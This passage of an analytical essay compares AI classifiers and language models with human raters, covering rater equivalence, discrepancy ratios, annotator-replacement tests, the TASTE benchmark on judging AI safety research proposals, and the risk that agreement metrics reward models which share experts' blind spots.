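The result depends on how well step 2 uses the raters' labels, since combining them poorly makes the classifier look better. Resnick and colleagues use other items to learn how to combine the labels. If 90% of the other items with two positive labels and one negative received another positive label next, the prediction is 90%. They score predictions by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

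They applied the measure to three older systems. The most successful was an early version of Jigsaw's classifier for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, each labeled by 10 to 20 people. Its rater equivalence was 4.24 before they recalibrated its probabilities and 7.63 after, with wide uncertainty. The classifier's creators had used a majority of ten as the truth and found that it beat groups of three but lost to groups of five. The creators also used a different sample of comments and different scoring measures, so the choice between scoring against one rater and scoring against a majority explains only part of the difference.

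A classifier that judged the credibility of news events from tweets had a rater equivalence of 0.48, so it was about as informative as asking one person about half of the events. The third "classifier" predicted which of two images people would prefer from the images' net votes on Reddit. Its rater equivalence was 2.39, so votes from hundreds or thousands of users predicted people's preferences less well than a poll of three people. When Resnick and colleagues used the raw share of raters as the prediction in step 2, the figure rose to 11.41, because a single vote then counted as near-certainty.

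A deferral system would need this figure for each kind of case. Jigsaw's could average 7.63 overall and still be below one for comments in an unfamiliar dialect, which would then be the comments worth sending to a moderator.

### When a model may replace an annotator

Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, compare a model's predictions with experts' answers while allowing for how much the experts disagree with one another. The simplest ratio of this kind divides the model's average disagreement with an expert by the experts' average disagreement with each other. A value below 1 means the model is closer to the experts than they are to one another. For yes-or-no questions, Daks and colleagues can calculate their measure from summary statistics, without the individual labels.

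On two medical imaging tasks, they report that their models far exceeded average human performance and beat the best experts in the data. This is possible even when the experts' own labels are the only reference. If experts are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, they disagree with each other on 32% of cases. A perfect model would disagree with each of them on only 20%, a ratio of 0.625. But a model could also get a low ratio by learning the habits the experts share, including the bad ones, without their individual mistakes.

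*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) turns the same kind of comparison into a statistical test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. The test sets aside one annotator at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or that annotator is closer to the others. The model wins against an annotator if it trails them by less than a margin ε, at a significance level that is usually 5%. It can replace the group if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

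Suppose the margin ε is 0.1. On 100 comments, the annotator is closer to the others on 20, the model is closer on 15, and they tie on the rest. The model is behind by 0.05, which is within the margin, but 100 comments are too few to rule out a gap of 0.1. The model would win with the same proportions on 1,000 comments. A model can therefore be slightly worse than every annotator and still pass. Calderon and colleagues allow this because a model is cheaper, so the margin works much like the penalty c for consulting an expert.

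This test requires every annotator to label the same items, which rarely happens in a hospital archive. *AltRA-Test* (November 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's label, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. In experiments with 18 language models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, the models passed in about half of the setups. The result depended mainly on the task, and about 100 items were often enough for the test.

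Both tests give one result for a whole collection, so a hospital would have to run them separately for each kind of case before using them to decide when to defer.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models with people on a task where no outcome was available. Given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, they had to pick the one in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

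Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, wrote the 135 proposals in the original pool for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Each label in the benchmark comes from a single researcher, who had to report strong confidence after the discussion and score the two proposals at least two points apart. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another supplied 27, so a model's score depends heavily on how closely its judgments match the tastes of those two people. Resnick and colleagues would instead draw the rater at random from the relevant population.

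The human figure comes from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. Often none of them had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew one researcher's score for each proposal and counted how often the labelled winner had the higher score. This method avoids identity and inclusion, and it scores people and models against the same labels. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

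The comparison is still uneven. The human figure leaves out seven pairs on which the scores drawn were tied, while Fable 5 had to answer all 92. Going by the published breakdown, Fable 5 scored about 61% on the other 85, so this matters little. It may matter more that the researchers discussed their answers and the models didn't. When a LessWrong reader pointed this out, a reply on behalf of *TASTE* accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

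The size of the gap also depends on four proposals that appear in 40 of the 92 pairs. Without those pairs, the human figure falls to about 70% and Fable 5's rises to 62%. A difference of eight points on 52 pairs could easily be chance.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Researchers | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92 | 77% | 60% |
| Without the four most frequent proposals | 52 | about 70% | 62% |
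| Written for different questions, question shown | 74 | 76% | 69% |
| Written for the same question, question shown | 18 | 82% | 31% |

The last row reflects the models' failure to follow one instruction. Everyone was told to ignore how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models kept using this to choose between proposals. Hiding the question raised Fable 5's score on these 18 pairs to 47%.

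Models released in the weeks after Fable 5 did no better. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 59%, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 51% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so none of the three models did clearly better than chance.

These results give a funder who wants to know which of two proposals a confident researcher would prefer a reason to ask another researcher. But a deferral system mostly needs help with close calls, which the benchmark deliberately excludes. Before Baig and colleagues required a two-point difference, researchers from separate discussions agreed on 68% of the strong-confidence choices made after discussion. For every other combination of confidence and stage, agreement was between 42% and 59%, or roughly chance. On pairs where agreement is near chance, neither a researcher nor a model could score well against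 another researcher's choice, even with excellent judgement.

The researchers also disagreed for different reasons. Baig and colleagues had a model classify the recorded discussions, and it attributed 17% of disagreements to someone misreading a proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. It attributed another 23% to different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, which experiments could sometimes settle, and 21% to researchers weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A single preference label combines all of these reasons, so a model can lose a point for expecting a different experimental result or for valuing novelty more.

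The gap also doesn't show whose choices would lead to better research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures whether models anticipate the work a research community later publishes, and warns that a good match doesn't by itself imply quality. However, its blinded experts judged the models' unmatched proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers. This is some evidence against the idea that models merely have different tastes, although it again relies on experts' opinions.

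*TasteVal* (2026) avoids relying on opinions by scoring research decisions on experimental results. At least two human experts, given the same computing budget and AI coding assistant, attempted each task. The best human attempt was the baseline, and the best model beat it. This doesn't contradict the lower score on TASTE, because choosing experiments with measurable results is a different skill from judging safety proposals. But it does mean that a funder can't infer from TASTE that researchers have better judgement than models about research in general.

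### The price of conformity

Agreement with people is the right target when their judgements set the standard. If a forum wants to remove what its members find offensive, a model that predicts their reactions better than a moderator does should make the decision. But the raters used to score the model have to resemble the members. Resnick and colleagues note that liberal and conservative raters may judge the same comment differently, so a model may match five raters from one group but fewer from the other.

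When there is a fact to get right, these measures can score a model higher for sharing the experts' mistakes. In the earlier blind-spot example, the experts were all wrong on the same tenth of cases. If two models are each right 85% of the time, the one that has learned the blind spot can score higher than the one with independent errors.

| | Another expert | Model with independent errors | Model with the blind spot |
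|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Agreement with one expert | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.861 |
| Simple discrepancy ratio | 1.00 | 1.63 | 0.78 |
| Rater equivalence, using majority votes | 1 | below 1 | 2.7 |
| Annotator test with three experts and ε = 0.1 | – | fails | passes, given enough cases |

The two models are equally accurate, but one seems worth almost three experts and the other less than one. Leaving the scored expert out doesn't help, because the remaining experts always get the same cases wrong. The model with independent errors is also more useful to these experts, since it is usually right on those cases.

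A cautious hospital might reply that it prefers software that conforms to radiologists' judgments. Mistakes can kill patients, and radiologists' mistakes are at least familiar. The software is unproven, and if it contradicts three radiologists, it is probably wrong.

We can test this reply by calculating how often fluid is present when the model reports it and all three radiologists report none. We assume that the model is right 85% of the time. In the second row, we also assume that the radiologists misjudge a tenth of the ill patients and a tenth of the healthy ones.

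| Radiologists' errors | Half of patients have fluid | 10% of patients have fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 80% of the time | 8% | 1% |
| Blind spot on a tenth of cases | 48% | 9% |

The radiologists are more likely to be right in all four situations, so if the hospital had to choose one answer, it would be sensible to choose theirs. But it can usually do something else, such as order a scan. If missing an effusion is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, scanning is worthwhile whenever the chance of fluid exceeds about 5%. That includes every situation in the table except the one with independent errors and few ill patients. Ignoring the model is therefore safe only if the radiologists have no serious blind spot, and their agreement can't establish that.

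The chest X-ray study by Huh and colleagues is also evidence against the reply. When the software and the majority of seven experts disagreed, the software was usually right, because it had found cancers the majority had missed. However, the study included too few healthy people to show how many false alarms the software would raise in ordinary screening.

The reply is strongest as a temporary policy for decisions that nobody can check in time. But if a model can earn trust only by agreeing with radiologists, its score drops whenever it notices something they miss, and it can't prove itself in those cases. The hospital could let the radiologists' answer stand for most patients and order scans for a random sample of the disagreements. A research funder could similarly support a few proposals that the model ranks highly and researchers don't, and a few with the opposite rankings, then compare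 what they produce.
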